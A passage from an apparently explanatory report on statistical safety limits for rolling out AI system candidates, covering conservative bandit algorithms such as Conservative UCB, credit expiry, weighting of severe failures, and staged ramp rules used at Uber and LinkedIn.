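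The stage-wise limit forbids even the first of these failures, since a candidate that always fails is far below 98.01%. It also creates a deadlock, because the team can't use the candidate on live requests until it knows the candidate meets the threshold, and live requests are the best way to find out. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) observes that most cautious learning methods first run the baseline to build up a surplus of performance, then use that surplus to explore. This is impossible when the limit applies to every episode (a complete task of several steps). The paper's methods still learn at a near-optimal rate, but part of their regret bound grows with the inverse square of the tolerated loss, so halving the tolerance makes that part four times as large.

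One way out of the deadlock is to use evidence from elsewhere. By the exact bounds given earlier, 5 failures in 500 trials narrowly miss the threshold, while 20 in 2,000 meet it. Under a strict stage-wise limit, these trials would have to come from offline or shadow tests, so the guarantee would hold only to the extent that those tests match live use.

Khezeli and Bitar instead take small steps away from the baseline. In their model, an action can be a blend, such as a combination of medical treatments, and a small change in the blend has a small effect on the expected reward. The learner starts with blends that are mostly baseline and uses the results to find safe actions further from the baseline. Two complete AI systems don't blend like this, so a team can only randomise between them.

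As under Wan and colleagues' condition, an ordinary 1% canary meets the stage-wise limit, however bad the candidate is, if the team treats the random mixture of systems as the choice. It fails the limit if the team treats the system each user gets as the choice. The difference matters because the first, looser reading does not protect the users who get the candidate.

The looser reading can still be useful if the team applies it separately to each type of request. *Eluder-Dimension-Free Regret for Stage-Wise Constrained Contextual Bandits via Offline Regression* (2025) does this, and warns that an average over all situations can hide an unsafe decision in one of them. Suppose 1% of requests are medical questions. A candidate that succeeds on 60% of those and 99.5% of the rest has an overall success rate of 99.1%, slightly better than the baseline.

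Khezeli and Bitar compared their method, designed for the stricter limit, with one designed for the cumulative limit in 250 simulated experiments. They set the threshold at 80% of the baseline's expected reward. The cumulative-limit method fell below the threshold early in learning. Khezeli and Bitar's method never did, but its regret grew faster at first. Moradipari and colleagues later reduced this drawback with a method that provably needs cautious, near-baseline actions only about log T times in T trials, compared with a bound of about √T for Khezeli and Bitar's method.

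A stage-wise limit applies to the expected result of a treatment, so it does not protect every patient in a clinical trial. A treatment that succeeds 98.01% of the time still fails about one patient in 50. Moradipari and colleagues go too far when they suggest that such a limit would keep a trial from harming any single patient.

### When the count starts and whether credit expires

The simplest answer to the banked million is to start counting when the rollout starts. Cheng (2026), in *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines*, uses past data to estimate success rates but gives them no credit. A team that wants some room at the start can add an explicit reserve, R₀, so that the limit becomes

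R₀ + (m₁ + m₂ + … + mₜ) − (1 − α)μ₀t ≥ 0.

Cheng stresses that a larger reserve permits a larger loss and is not extra evidence of safety. The reserve is more transparent than old credit because somebody has to choose the number and defend it.

Starting the count later only postpones the problem. After 100 days of a 5% canary with an equally good candidate, the two systems have again handled a million requests with a 99% success rate, and the credit is back at 9,900. If an update then broke the candidate, the limit would again allow 10,101 failures in a row.

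To prevent this, credit has to expire. *Linear Bandits under Exact Sliding-Window Constraints* (Hosseini, Abbasi-Yadkori and Vakili, 2026) studies limits that every run of w consecutive actions must satisfy. Such a limit applies to each action if w is 1, and only to the test as a whole if w is the length of the test. The paper's guarantees assume that the allowed sequences of actions are known in advance, as they would be with a cap on spending. Success rates in a rollout are unknown, so a window limit on them would also need confidence bounds.

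Credit can also fade gradually. Statisticians have a similar problem with long series of hypothesis tests, where a good early run can offset a cluster of later errors, which they call piggybacking. *Online control of the false discovery rate with decaying memory* (2017) introduced a measure of error that gives older tests progressively less weight. *Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series* (2021) applies the idea to automatic alarms, with a constant discount factor at each step. In the running example, a team could multiply its credit by 0.9999 before each trial. The baseline could then never build up a credit of more than 99, which covers about 100 consecutive failures.

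The table shows how many times in a row a useless candidate could fail under each limit, right after the baseline's million trials.

| Limit | Consecutive failures allowed |
|---|---|
| Cumulative, α = 1%, counting all past baseline trials | 10,101 |
| Cumulative, α = 1%, counting from the start of the rollout | None at first |
| The same, with a reserve of 100 | 102 |
| Cumulative, α = 1%, over every 10,000 consecutive trials | 100 |
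| Absolute safety budget of 100 | 102, when the test stops |
| Stage-wise, with a threshold of 98.01% for each system | None |

Losses expire along with credit, so a candidate that fails 100 times every day can stay within the 10,000-trial window's limit forever and cause 36,500 failures in a year. A cautious team would therefore use a window to limit the size of a sudden failure and an absolute budget to limit total failures.

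### One catastrophe and many poor answers

All these limits treat failures as equal. A dull answer and one that deletes a user's files both score 0, so the average barely moves when a severe harm falls on a few people. The average does drop when a failure affects many people at once. Si and colleagues cite Facebook's outage of October 2021 as an example of what one mistake can do, and an outage like that would use up any reasonable budget within minutes.

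A team could give severe failures more weight. Suppose a catastrophe counts as much as 1,000 poor answers, so that a success scores 1, a poor answer 0 and a catastrophe −999. The banked million would then allow nine catastrophes, far fewer than 10,101, but good answers could still offset catastrophes. Someone would also have to choose the weight. A weight of 100 or 10,000 might be as easy to defend and lead to a different decision.

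Heavy weights also make the average very hard to estimate. If the candidate causes a catastrophe once in 10,000 requests, the variance of a single score rises from about 0.01 to about 100. Catastrophes then account for ten times as much expected loss as poor answers at the usual 1% rate, yet 500 trials have a 95% chance of containing none. A rule that allows for the worst case avoids underestimating the loss, but with a safety budget of 100 it could not permit even one candidate trial, because a single catastrophe would exceed the budget.

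Setting a separate limit for each harm keeps good answers from offsetting disasters. Moradipari and colleagues extend their method to a limit on a second measure, which has its own unknown parameter and feedback. A team could use the second measure for severe harm and the first for general quality. But a fractional limit is a poor choice for rare harms. If the baseline avoids severe harm on 99.99% of requests, an α of 1% lets that figure fall to 98.99%, which would make severe harm about 100 times as common. The limit should instead apply to the rate of harm itself, for example by capping it at twice the baseline's rate. Checking such a limit takes about eight months at a 5% share, by the earlier calculation for rare failures.

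Each additional limit also needs its own evidence. If an overall error probability of 5% is divided equally among 20 limits, each is allowed 0.25%, and the upper bound on the harm rate after n trials without harm rises from about 3/n to about 6/n. The team must also list the harms in advance, so a harm that nobody thought of has no limit.

For irreversible harms, a team can rule out live exposure. The candidate might draft payments but not send them, or propose deletions for a person to approve. This is the strongest protection where software permissions can enforce it, because it does not depend on estimating a tiny probability. It works less well for text, since a user can act on bad medical advice and nobody can undo the result. It also leaves the team with no live evidence on the excluded tasks. If the team later wants the candidate to do those tasks alone, it will have to rely on offline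 tests or accept a first live trial.

### Choosing the best of several candidates under a safety budget

A safety budget can also end a test before the team has learned enough to choose well. Si and colleagues study this risk for K candidates and a baseline with a known average reward. Every trial goes to one of the candidates, each of which gets a fixed share. The test ends after T trials or when the loss relative to the baseline reaches C. The team then picks the candidate with the highest observed average reward, and the aim is to minimise the chance that this is the wrong one.

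Their main result uses large-deviation theory, which describes how fast the probability of a rare event shrinks as a sample grows. Let candidate 1 be the best, let πⱼ be candidate j's share and μⱼ its mean, and suppose that all outcomes follow normal distributions with the same variance, σ². Two quantities matter:

M = the smallest value of (μ₁ − μⱼ)² / (1/π₁ + 1/πⱼ) over the other candidates

D = π₁(μ₁ − μ₀) + … + π_K(μ_K − μ₀)

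M measures how well the test separates the best candidate from the rival that is hardest to rule out. D is the average gain per trial over the baseline. When T and C are both large and T/C is close to β, the chance of a wrong choice is roughly e^(−CR), where R is the smaller of

(D + √(D² + M)) / σ² and βM / (2σ²).

The expression with the square root covers tests that run out of budget, and the other covers tests that reach T. If D is negative, the budget typically lasts about C/|D| trials. Giving more trials to the best candidate raises D and makes an early stop less likely. Si and colleagues prove that, when variances are equal, the best candidate should therefore get at least as large a share of trials as it would without a budget. Neyman allocation, by contrast, usually gives more trials to a candidate that fails more often.

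The simulations used four candidates, a baseline mean of 0 and tests of up to 20,000 trials. They compared equal shares, the ideal shares without a budget and the ideal shares with one. In the first setting, T/C was 1,000 and the candidates' means were 0.2, 0.1, 0 and −0.1. In the second, T/C was 50 and the means were 0, −0.1, −0.2 and −0.3, so no candidate was better than the baseline. The best candidate's ideal share without a budget is about 46% in both settings. According to the formula, the budget raises it to about 89% in the first setting and 74% in the second.

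The second setting shows why the shift helps. At 20,000 trials, C is 400. Equal shares lose 0.15 per trial on average and use up the budget after about 2,700 trials. The shares that would be best without a budget make it last for about 6,000 trials, and the adjusted shares for about 12,000. If σ² is 1, the formula gives a chance of a wrong choice of roughly 19% for equal shares, 0.2% for the best shares without a budget and 0.06% for the adjusted shares. These figures leave out factors that can matter in a test of this size, but the advantage over equal shares is large.

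A team can't set these shares in advance, because they depend on the means it is trying to learn. Si and colleagues suggest an adaptive version that samples from current beliefs about the candidates and usually tests the apparent best, but sometimes tests a rival. They prove that its shares approach the ideal shares in the long run.

Si and colleagues checked the assumption of normal outcomes by repeating the simulations with outcomes of only 1 or −1. This was a mild test, since the variances still lay between 0.91 and 1. In the running example, the outcomes of a 98% candidate have almost twice the variance of those of a 99% candidate, so the theorem about the best candidate's share does not apply directly. The work also appears in Si's Stanford thesis, *Essays on trustworthy data-driven decision making* (2022). In November 2026, Si still listed the paper as a preprint in *Preprints and Publications*.

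## Letting baseline trials pay for candidate trials

Under a cumulative limit, baseline trials add credit that candidate trials may use up. The team doesn't know the candidate's success rate, so it needs a rule that estimates the remaining credit and chooses a system for each request. Wu and colleagues built such a rule, Conservative UCB, by adding a safety check to a standard method for bandit problems.

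### Bandits and regret

In a multi-armed bandit problem, a player faces several slot machines with unknown average payouts. The player chooses one at a time and sees only its payout. In a rollout, the machines are the baseline and K candidates. A trial shows how one system handled a request, but not how the others would have handled it.

Regret measures what the player loses by not knowing the best machine. Let μ* be the highest success rate among the systems, and let mₛ again be the success rate of the system that handles trial s. Then

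regret after n trials = nμ* − (m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ).

If the baseline succeeds on 99% of requests and a candidate on 99.5%, sending 10,000 requests to the baseline gives a regret of 50 expected successes. The loss relative to the baseline is zero. A team that never tries anything new therefore stays within every limit on that loss, but its regret grows in proportion to the number of requests whenever a candidate is better.

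A good bandit rule makes regret grow more slowly than n. The upper confidence bound (UCB) rule does this through optimism. It uses the data to compute an upper bound on each option's plausible success rate, then chooses the option with the highest bound. An option can rank first because it has done well or because it has had few trials. If it is poor, further trials soon lower its bound. UCB's worst-case regret is of order √(Kn), ignoring logarithmic factors. But ordinary UCB doesn't protect the baseline, so it would send the first request to an untested candidate.

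### Conservative UCB line by line

Suppose we know the baseline's rate μ₀, the baseline has handled T₀ trials, and candidate i has handled Tᵢ. Conservative UCB takes four steps before trial t.

1. For each candidate, compute the margin wᵢ = √(ψ(Tᵢ)/Tᵢ), where ψ(s) = 2 ln(Ks³/δ). The upper bound is the observed mean plus wᵢ. The lower bound, λᵢ, is the observed mean minus wᵢ, or 0 if that is negative. An untested candidate has a lower bound of 0 and no upper limit. Both bounds for the baseline equal μ₀.
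2. Find the system with the highest upper bound, and call it J.
3. Estimate the credit that would remain after using J, with every candidate at its lower bound:
 ξ = μ₀T₀ + (λ₁T₁ + … + λ_K T_K) + λ_J − (1 − α)μ₀t.
4. If ξ is zero or more, use J. Otherwise, use the baseline.

The rule thus uses optimistic estimates to select the candidate most worth testing and pessimistic ones to determine whether the team has enough credit to test it. The s³ in the margin makes the bounds wide enough to hold for all candidates at every trial, with probability 1 − δ. Step 3 applies the latest lower bounds to all past trials, so later good results can restore credit that the rule deducted earlier.

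### The first candidate trials

In the running example, μ₀ is 99% and α is 1%. Let there be one candidate, and let δ be 5%. After t − 1 baseline trials and none with the candidate,

ξ = 0.99(t − 1) + 0 − 0.9801t = 0.0099t − 0.99.

This reaches zero at t = 100, so the candidate gets the hundredth request, after the 99 baseline trials from the earlier calculation.

Suppose that trial succeeds. The observed mean is now 1, but the margin is √(2 ln 20), or about 2.45, so the lower bound is still 0 and the rule deducts as much credit as it would for a failure. The baseline handles the next 99 requests, and the candidate gets its second trial on request 200. If it fails, the mean is 0.5, the margin is 2.25 and the lower bound is again 0, so another 99 baseline trials follow. At first, Conservative UCB therefore sends 1% of requests to the candidate whatever the results, just as a 1% canary would.

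The results begin to matter after about 26 candidate trials. By then, a candidate that has always succeeded has a lower bound just above 0. If a candidate has always failed, its upper bound falls below the baseline's 99% after 27 failures, and the rule drops it after about 2,700 requests.

A candidate as good as the baseline gets a steadily growing share. When both systems succeed on 99% of requests, every request adds 0.0099 to the true credit, whichever system handles it. The pessimistic estimate subtracts T₁ times the margin, which is √(T₁ψ(T₁)). The rule therefore allows candidate trials as long as

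√(T₁ψ(T₁)) ≤ 0.0099t.

The left side grows roughly as the square root of T₁, so the number of candidate trials can grow almost as fast as the square of the elapsed time. The table assumes 10,000 requests a day and an observed candidate rate that stays at 99%.

| End of day | Candidate trials so far | Candidate's current share of requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 4% |
| 5 | 4,400 | 16% |
| 10 | 15,400 | 28% |
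| 30 | 116,000 | 72% |
| 44 | 235,000 | 100% |

This looks much like a staged rollout, although nobody has set the stages. The margin in step 1 also allows for outcomes that are noisier than successes and failures. For outcomes between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality justifies a margin half as wide, which would let the candidate reach a full share after about 10 days.

Even with the narrower margin, the rule is very slow to drop a candidate that is slightly worse. The upper bound for a 98% candidate stays above 99% until it has handled nearly 200,000 requests, which takes about 40 days and causes about 2,000 extra failures. A test of fixed size could tell the two rates apart with about 2,000 candidate trials. The rule needs more because its margins have to hold at every trial and don't account for how little outcomes vary when the success rate is near 99%. The rule is still within its limit,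 which allows almost 4,000 lost successes over that period, but a team using it would be wise to add a separate test for withdrawing a candidate.

### Building all the credit first

A simpler plan, which Wu and colleagues call BudgetFirst, runs only the baseline until the accumulated credit could cover the worst regret that ordinary UCB is likely to have in the rest of the test. It then runs UCB without a safety check.

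The wait is long because UCB's worst-case regret grows with the length of the test. For a one-year test with 3.65 million requests and one candidate, that regret is about 4,600, ignoring constants. The baseline adds 0.0099 of credit per request, so it needs about 46 days to build up this much, and the team learns nothing about the candidate during that time. Conservative UCB tries the candidate on the hundredth request and uses the results to reduce the credit it needs.

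BudgetFirst multiplies the usual regret by a factor of order 1/(αμ₀), about 101 in the example, whereas Conservative UCB only adds a term to the usual regret.

### The price of the limit

With probability at least 1 − δ, Conservative UCB stays within its limit at every trial, and its regret is at most of order

√(nKL) + KL/(αμ₀), where L = ψ(n).

The first term is the usual regret of UCB. The second is the regret that the limit adds. Halving α doubles this added regret, but it grows only logarithmically with the length of the test.

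The proof considers the case where all the confidence bounds hold. The estimated credit then never exceeds the true credit, so the limit holds. UCB also stops choosing a candidate that is Δ worse than the best system after about 4L/Δ² trials.

It remains to count the baseline trials. Consider the last time the rule falls back on the baseline because ξ is negative. At that moment, the credit from all earlier baseline trials, αμ₀T₀, is smaller than what the rule has deducted for the candidates, give or take one trial. For candidate i, the deduction is at most

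Tᵢ((1 − α)μ₀ − μᵢ) + √(LTᵢ),

where μᵢ is its true success rate. If the candidate is poor, Tᵢ is limited, so the deduction is too. If the candidate is good, the first part is negative and eventually outweighs the square root. Either way, the total deduction has a ceiling that depends on n only through L, and so does the number of baseline trials.

If the candidate never fails, the rule with the narrower margin would still use the baseline on about 20,000 requests. About 200 of those requests would fail because of the limit, since the candidate would have handled them correctly.

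Wu and colleagues also prove that no other rule can avoid a price of this kind. They consider outcomes that follow normal distributions with a variance of 1, and rules that meet the limit in expectation for every possible set of candidate rates. Under mild conditions on μ₀, any such rule has an expected regret, for some set of rates, of at least the larger of

√(Kn)/7.2 and K/(51.5αμ₀).

The argument compares a situation where every candidate is worse than the baseline by Δ with one where a single candidate is better by Δ. Telling them apart takes at least about 1/(4Δ²) trials of each candidate. If all K candidates are worse, those trials lose K/(4Δ) in total, and the limit allows a loss of only αμ₀n. When Δ is K/(4αμ₀n), the necessary trials would use up the whole allowance. A rule that stays within the limit must therefore risk missing an improvement of this size, and missing it for n trials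 loses nΔ, or K/(4αμ₀).

The loss added by the safety limit matters most when the limit is very strict. With one candidate, a baseline mean of 0.5 and 10,000 trials, K/(51.5αμ₀) is the larger of the two lower bounds only if α is below about 0.28%. Under looser limits, the ordinary loss from learning is larger.

Wu and colleagues tested the rules in simulations with a baseline mean of 0.5 and four candidates with means of 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, averaging about 4,000 runs for each setting. With α at 10%, the average regret of Conservative UCB eventually came close to that of ordinary UCB, while BudgetFirst had to build up a large credit first. The test was fairly easy because the best candidate was 10 points better than the baseline, whereas a reliable AI system may have less than one point left to gain.

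### When the baseline's rate is uncertain

If the team has to estimate the baseline's rate as well, the pessimistic assumption is usually that the rate is high, because the candidate then has more to match. Wu and colleagues replace μ₀ with an upper bound, u₀, and compute

ξ = (λ₁T₁ + … + λ_K T_K) + λ_J + (T₀ − (1 − α)t)u₀.

Before the first candidate trial, T₀ is t − 1, so with α at 1% the factor multiplying u₀ is 0.01t − 1. This factor reaches zero at t = 100 whatever the value of u₀, so the first candidate trial still comes on the hundredth request even if the team knows nothing about the baseline. The bound on regret keeps the same order, and not knowing the baseline made relatively little difference in the simulations.

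However, comparing a lower bound for the candidate with an upper bound for the baseline can be too cautious. Suppose the two systems have the same success rate, somewhere between 95% and 100%. With α at 1%, the separate bounds give 0.95 − 0.99 × 1, or −0.04, so a candidate trial seems to use up credit. But if both rates equal r, the true change in credit is r − 0.99r, which is at least 0.0095. Cheng avoids this error by bounding the difference between the systems directly.

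In Cheng's simulations, the rule chose among 32 new candidates and the baseline in each of 200 rounds, after 20 earlier observations of varied options. It fell back on the baseline 88.2% of the time with separate bounds and 19.4% of the time with direct comparison. Recalculating the credit from all past choices with the latest data reduced this to 0.5%. When the earlier observations came only from the baseline, direct comparison reduced the figure only from 94.1% to 91.8%, while recalculation reduced it to 12.1%. No version with a safety check broke the limit.

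These gains depend on a model in which the same few unknown numbers determine every option's reward, so an error in one estimate also appears in the others. Two AI systems scored separately share much less error. Cheng's results also do not cover parameters that change over time or rewards that don't fit the linear model.

### Decisions that depend on the request

So far, each system has had a single success rate. In a contextual bandit, the rule chooses a system using features of the request, such as its topic or length. Its estimates can then show that a candidate is good at translation but poor at arithmetic.

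*Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) assumes that the expected reward is a weighted sum of features, with the same unknown weights for every choice, so each result also gives information about untried choices. Its rule keeps a set of weights that fit the data and finds the choice that would do best under the most favourable weights in the set. It makes that choice only if the cumulative reward would meet the limit under the least favourable weights, and otherwise follows the baseline.

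If the baseline's expected reward is also known for every request and never falls below some positive minimum, the number of times the rule falls back on the baseline has a ceiling that does not grow with the length of the test. A second version learns the baseline's reward, and its regret grows at the same rate as the first version's. In simulations with 100 choices and four features, the rule always stayed within the limit, while the same method without a safety check broke it in a significant share of the first 1,000 rounds.

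*Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* investigates why such rules use the baseline so much. In its simulations, an ideal version of Conservative UCB that can check the limit exactly has almost as little regret as ordinary UCB. Most of the added regret therefore comes from loose estimates of the credit rather than from the limit itself.

The paper makes two changes. It estimates past performance from the sum of the rewards received, minus one margin for chance, instead of using a separate margin for each option. It also lets the rule choose the most promising option among those the safety constraint allows, so the request no longer goes straight to the baseline when the first choice is ruled out. The tests used 70 sets of ten options with yes-or-no outcomes and an α of 5%. In the set where the new rule had the smallest advantage, the better estimate alone reduced regret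 by 43%, the wider choice alone by 12%, and both together by more than 51%. The worst-case bound on regret is of the same order as before. A typical rollout would gain little, because with a single candidate there is no second choice and only one margin to begin with.

Many outcomes don't follow a weighted sum of features. *Conservative Contextual Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2025) uses a general prediction model, such as a neural network, to estimate the cost of each choice. Its rule usually picks the choice with the lowest predicted cost, and the probability of picking any other choice falls as its predicted cost rises. Before using a pick, the rule adds a margin for prediction error to the total predicted cost so far. The main assumption is that the model can represent the true cost function. With neural networks, the regret bound over T trials is of order √(KT) + K/α, ignoring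 logarithmic factors.

The limit in this work applies to costs, so the rule's total cost may be at most (1 + α) times the baseline's. If a failure costs 1 and the baseline fails 1% of the time, an α of 1% allows a failure rate of 1.01%. A limit that instead lets successes fall by 1% of the baseline's allows a failure rate of 1.99%. For a reliable system, a team that copies α from one kind of limit to the other will therefore get a very different level of protection.

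Deb and colleagues tested their rules on public classification data. The rules had lower regret than a linear rule and stayed within the limit. But the theoretical margin is too wide for small tests. At an error probability of 5%, it is larger than the greatest possible loss for at least the first 1,400 or so candidate trials.

Recent work has extended these rules to other kinds of feedback and other limits. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) applies a limit to each choice separately in a linear model. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) studies preferences, such as when a user picks the better of two answers from language models. Preferences reveal only the difference in quality between them, so the credit test of Kazerouni and colleagues may never become more certain, and regret can then grow in proportion to the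 number of trials.

They solve this by scoring each answer by its probability of beating the best answer available. When the credit is too low for two new answers, the rule shows the baseline's answer next to one chosen to provide information, since showing the baseline's answer twice would provide none. In simulations with a linear model and an α of 5%, the method without a safety check fell to 84% of the baseline's cumulative score and stayed below the required 95% for about 100 rounds. The conservative rule never fell below 99%, but had 1.39 times as much regret. To get these results, Deb and colleagues shrank the conservative rule's confidence margins to a twentieth of their theoretical width, so the simulations support the method but not its formal guarantee. The limit also counts only the better of the two answers. That is reasonable when users ignore the worse one, but a good answer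 doesn't protect a user who follows the bad medical advice beside it.

### Candidates whose results can change arbitrarily

All these guarantees rely on a fixed success rate or a fixed relation between features and outcomes. Wu and colleagues also analyse an adversarial version, in which the candidates' rewards can be any sequence of numbers between 0 and 1. An imaginary opponent who knows the rule may choose the sequence but cannot predict the rule's random choices. Regret is now the difference between the total reward of the best single system in hindsight and the rule's total reward.

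Past results no longer give a lower bound on the next one, so the rule counts the rewards actually received and assumes that the next candidate trial will score 0. It lets an ordinary adversarial bandit algorithm choose whenever

(x₁ + x₂ + … + xₜ₋₁) − (1 − α)μ₀t ≥ 0,

and uses the baseline otherwise.

In the running example, the first candidate trial again comes no earlier than the hundredth request. If it fails, the credit falls to 0 and the baseline must handle the next 99 requests. If it succeeds, the credit rises from 0.98 to 1.00 and the candidate may handle the next request. Unlike the earlier rule, this one gives full credit for a success even if it was due to luck.

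The rule is certain to stay within the limit only because the baseline is assumed to score exactly μ₀ on every trial. A real baseline scores 1 or 0, so the team would have to record its average instead of each outcome. The assumption also rules out drift in the baseline. If harder requests reduced its success rate to 97%, each baseline trial would reduce the credit by about 0.01 instead of adding to it, and falling back on the baseline would no longer restore safety. The adversarial version therefore covers a candidate that changes unpredictably, but not a change in the requests that affects both systems.

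The proven bound on the regret added by the safety limit rises from order KL/(αμ₀) to KL²/(αμ₀)². In the example, that is an increase of about 100 times, not counting the extra logarithm. Adversarial rewards alone do not explain the increase. According to the textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), adversarial regret over T trials without a safety limit is at most of order √(KT log K), which is about the same as the worst case with fixed rates.

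The square comes from how the proof counts baseline trials. Ignoring logarithms, the credit grows in proportion to t and the algorithm's worst-case regret in proportion to √(Kt). The credit overtakes the regret when t is of order K/(αμ₀)², and the proof counts every trial up to that point as a full lost success. But a baseline that succeeds 99% of the time loses at most 0.01 successes per trial, so the true loss is at most about a hundredth of the stated one. Wu and colleagues left open whether the higher loss in general is due to their algorithm, their analysis or the problem itself.

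Wu and colleagues cite earlier work showing that if the learner can see how every option would have done on each trial, its loss relative to a default option can stay constant with practically no increase in regret. A shadow test comes close to providing this information for any outcome it can score.

*Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* drops the assumption that the baseline's reward is fixed. Its algorithm follows a learner on some trials and the baseline on the rest. It doubles the learner's share of trials when the learner's estimated results are sufficiently better than the baseline's, and restarts with a smaller share when the learner's estimated regret exceeds a set limit. The earlier logarithmic bound on expected loss still holds, even if all rewards vary arbitrarily, and regret stays near √T.

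This result requires coverage, meaning that the baseline already uses every component of the available options with positive probability, so baseline trials also provide evidence about the alternatives. The paper proves that without coverage, keeping the loss relative to the baseline logarithmic can force a regret of order T/log T, which is almost as bad as never learning. A delivery service has coverage if its current routes together use every road, even if it has never tried some of the possible routes. An established language model does not have coverage, because its trials provide no evidence about a new model's answers. The team could create coverage by redefining the baseline as a mixture that sends 1% of requests to the new model, but that would mean accepting the new model's failures on those requests in advance.

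## Choosing the size of each rollout stage

Conservative UCB can switch systems with every request, but most rollout teams change the candidate's share only a few times. Each time, they must decide how large the next stage can be, given the results so far and the remaining safety budget.

### Why teams decide in batches

*Adaptive Experimentation at Scale* (2023) notes that changing an allocation is difficult because results arrive late and each change takes engineering work. Even companies with advanced testing platforms have little organisational incentive to keep changing it. The paper's method plans the whole test around a small, fixed number of changes, whereas most bandit theory studies what happens as that number grows without limit.

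Deciding in batches makes it harder to stay safe. Like Wu and colleagues' lower bound, a proof in *Prudent-Banker* (2026) compares a situation where a new option is slightly worse than the baseline with one where it is slightly better. When results stay hidden until a batch ends, telling the two situations apart takes longer. The difficulty depends on the sum of the squared batch lengths. For 10,000 requests, that sum is 10 million with ten equal batches and 50 million with two.

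### A loss that nobody observes

The team cannot observe the loss that counts against its safety budget, because that loss depends on how the baseline would have done on requests the candidate handled instead. Suppose the candidate fails on 10 of 500 requests. The loss is 10 minus the number of those 500 requests that the baseline would have failed on. A baseline with a 99% success rate would have failed on about 5, give or take 2, so the best estimate of the loss is 5, but the true figure could easily be 3 or 7. More baseline trials would improve the estimate of the baseline's success rate, but they could not show exactly how many of those 500 requests it would have failed on.

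If a grader can score answers without waiting for the user's reaction, the team can run the baseline in shadow on the candidate's requests and measure most of the loss directly. Otherwise, the team has to estimate the loss, and any rule for stage sizes has to allow for error in that estimate.

### Uber's three ramps

Zhao and colleagues compared three rules for increasing the candidate's share. With each rule, a separate monitor continually checks the results and can stop the rollout.

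The time-based ramp follows a fixed schedule, like Uber's five-day example. The power-based ramp is sized to include enough users to detect the smallest decline the engineer cares about. For the assistant in the running example, detecting a fall from 99% to 98% with 80% power takes about 3,700 trials of each version by Uber's formula. If the candidate seems to be two points worse, the target drops to about 1,200, because a larger difference is easier to confirm. A cap on each stage keeps the ramp from growing too quickly.

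The risk-based ramp starts from a tolerable loss, C, and a tolerable probability, R, of exceeding it. Let N be the total number of candidate users by the end of the next stage, and let d be the true difference between the candidate's mean and the baseline's. The rule requires that

P(N × d ≤ −C, given the data) ≤ R.

The rule is Bayesian, which means that it starts with a probability distribution for the unknown quantities, called the prior, and updates it with data to get the posterior. If the posterior for d is a normal distribution with mean a and standard deviation s, the largest permitted total is

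N = C / (zs − a),

where z is 1.28 when R is 10%. The denominator is a pessimistic estimate of the loss per user. Subtracting the users who have already had the candidate gives the size of the next stage.

Suppose the assistant's team accepts a loss of 50 successes, and each version has handled 500 requests. If the candidate succeeded on 98% and the baseline on 99%, the pessimistic loss is about 0.02 successes per request, ignoring the prior. The candidate can then handle about 2,500 requests in total, which leaves about 2,000 for the next day's stage, or 20% of that day's requests. If both versions succeeded on 99%, the formula gives the candidate more than half of the next day's requests, so Uber's cap of 50% applies. The team uses a separate power calculation to decide when to go from 50% to full release.

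Zhao and colleagues tested the ramps on a week of session data from a harmless feature and corrected for repeated sessions by the same user. They ran 200 tests with no difference between the versions and 200 with an artificial change that averaged 5%. The monitor detected the change in at least 97% of runs under every ramp.

| Ramp | Hours to detect the change | Hours to release a harmless feature | Average loss with the change | Runs that exceeded C |
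|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-based: 1%, 5%, 20%, 50% | 58 | 67 | 135 | 12% |
| Time-based: 1%, 10%, 20%, 50% | 52 | 63 | 141 | 22% |
| Power-based | 54 | 60 | 124 | 14% |
| Risk-based | 44 | 52 | 127 | 12% |

The risk-based ramp was the fastest in both kinds of test, but it was not clearly safer. With 200 runs, the difference between 12% and 14% could easily be chance, and the slower time-based ramp exceeded the limit just as rarely. On artificial data with independent outcomes, the risk-based ramp exceeded C in about 10% of runs, as intended, while the other ramps did so in 5% to 9%. The advantage of the risk-based ramp is that a team can choose a level of risk and then move as fast as that level permits.

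The rule also applies R separately at each stage, so it doesn't by itself limit the risk for the whole rollout. If each of four stages carried an independent 10% risk of exceeding C, the overall risk would be 34%. The tests stayed well below that, probably because the monitor stopped most harmful rollouts early.

Zhao and colleagues recommend starting with the time-based ramp, which is easy to run and, in their view, safe enough for most business purposes. This is sensible for ordinary features, but it is risky for a candidate whose failures could be serious, because a fixed schedule expands the rollout even when there is little evidence.

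### LinkedIn's SQR framework

LinkedIn worried instead that its rollouts were too slow. Xu, Duan and Huang (2018) report in *SQR* that the company ran over 5,000 experiments a year and that the average experiment went through four stages of about six days each. In 2015, its staff used more than 300 different sequences of rollout percentages. They also kept experiments at 5% for about as long as at 50%, although a 5% stage gives a much less precise comparison.

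A long test at a small share of users can do more harm than a short test at a large share. Xu and colleagues consider a feature that reduces revenue by 1%. In their example, a two-week test at a 10% share exposes as many user-days as 1.4 days of full release, but doesn't detect the decline. A two-day test at 50% detects it with the equivalent of one day of full release. This is partly because many of the same people return each day, so extending a test beyond a week adds little precision.

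SQR, short for speed, quality and risk, divides a rollout into four phases. The first uses small stages to limit the damage from a bad feature. The second is a stage at 50%, where the comparison is most precise, and lasts at least a week. In the third, the team can add short stages, for example at 75%, to check that its servers can carry the load. In the fourth, it can keep a small group on the old version for a month or more to study long-term effects.

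In the early phase, SQR measures the risk of expanding to a share q as

risk = |relative change in the metric| × share of users affected × q.

If a feature changes a metric by 4% for the users it affects, and it affects half of all users, the risk at a 10% share is 0.2%. The owner of each metric sets a tolerance for the harm one experiment may do to it in a day. With a tolerance of 0.25%, this feature could go to 10% but not to 25%, where the risk would be 0.5%. The formula sets a minimum for both the fraction of users affected and the rollout share, so a terrible feature still counts as risky when it reaches very few people. The formula ignores the direction of the change, so a large improvement also counts as a risk.

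Each day, a statistical test classifies each possible share, from 1% to 50%, as tolerable, too risky or undecided, and the rule picks the largest tolerable share. LinkedIn set the test to allow up to a 20% chance of accepting a share that is too risky, but only a 1% chance of refusing one that is tolerable. Xu and colleagues justify this by saying that the company can catch bad experiments quickly. After seven days without a decision, the recommendation is to expand anyway.

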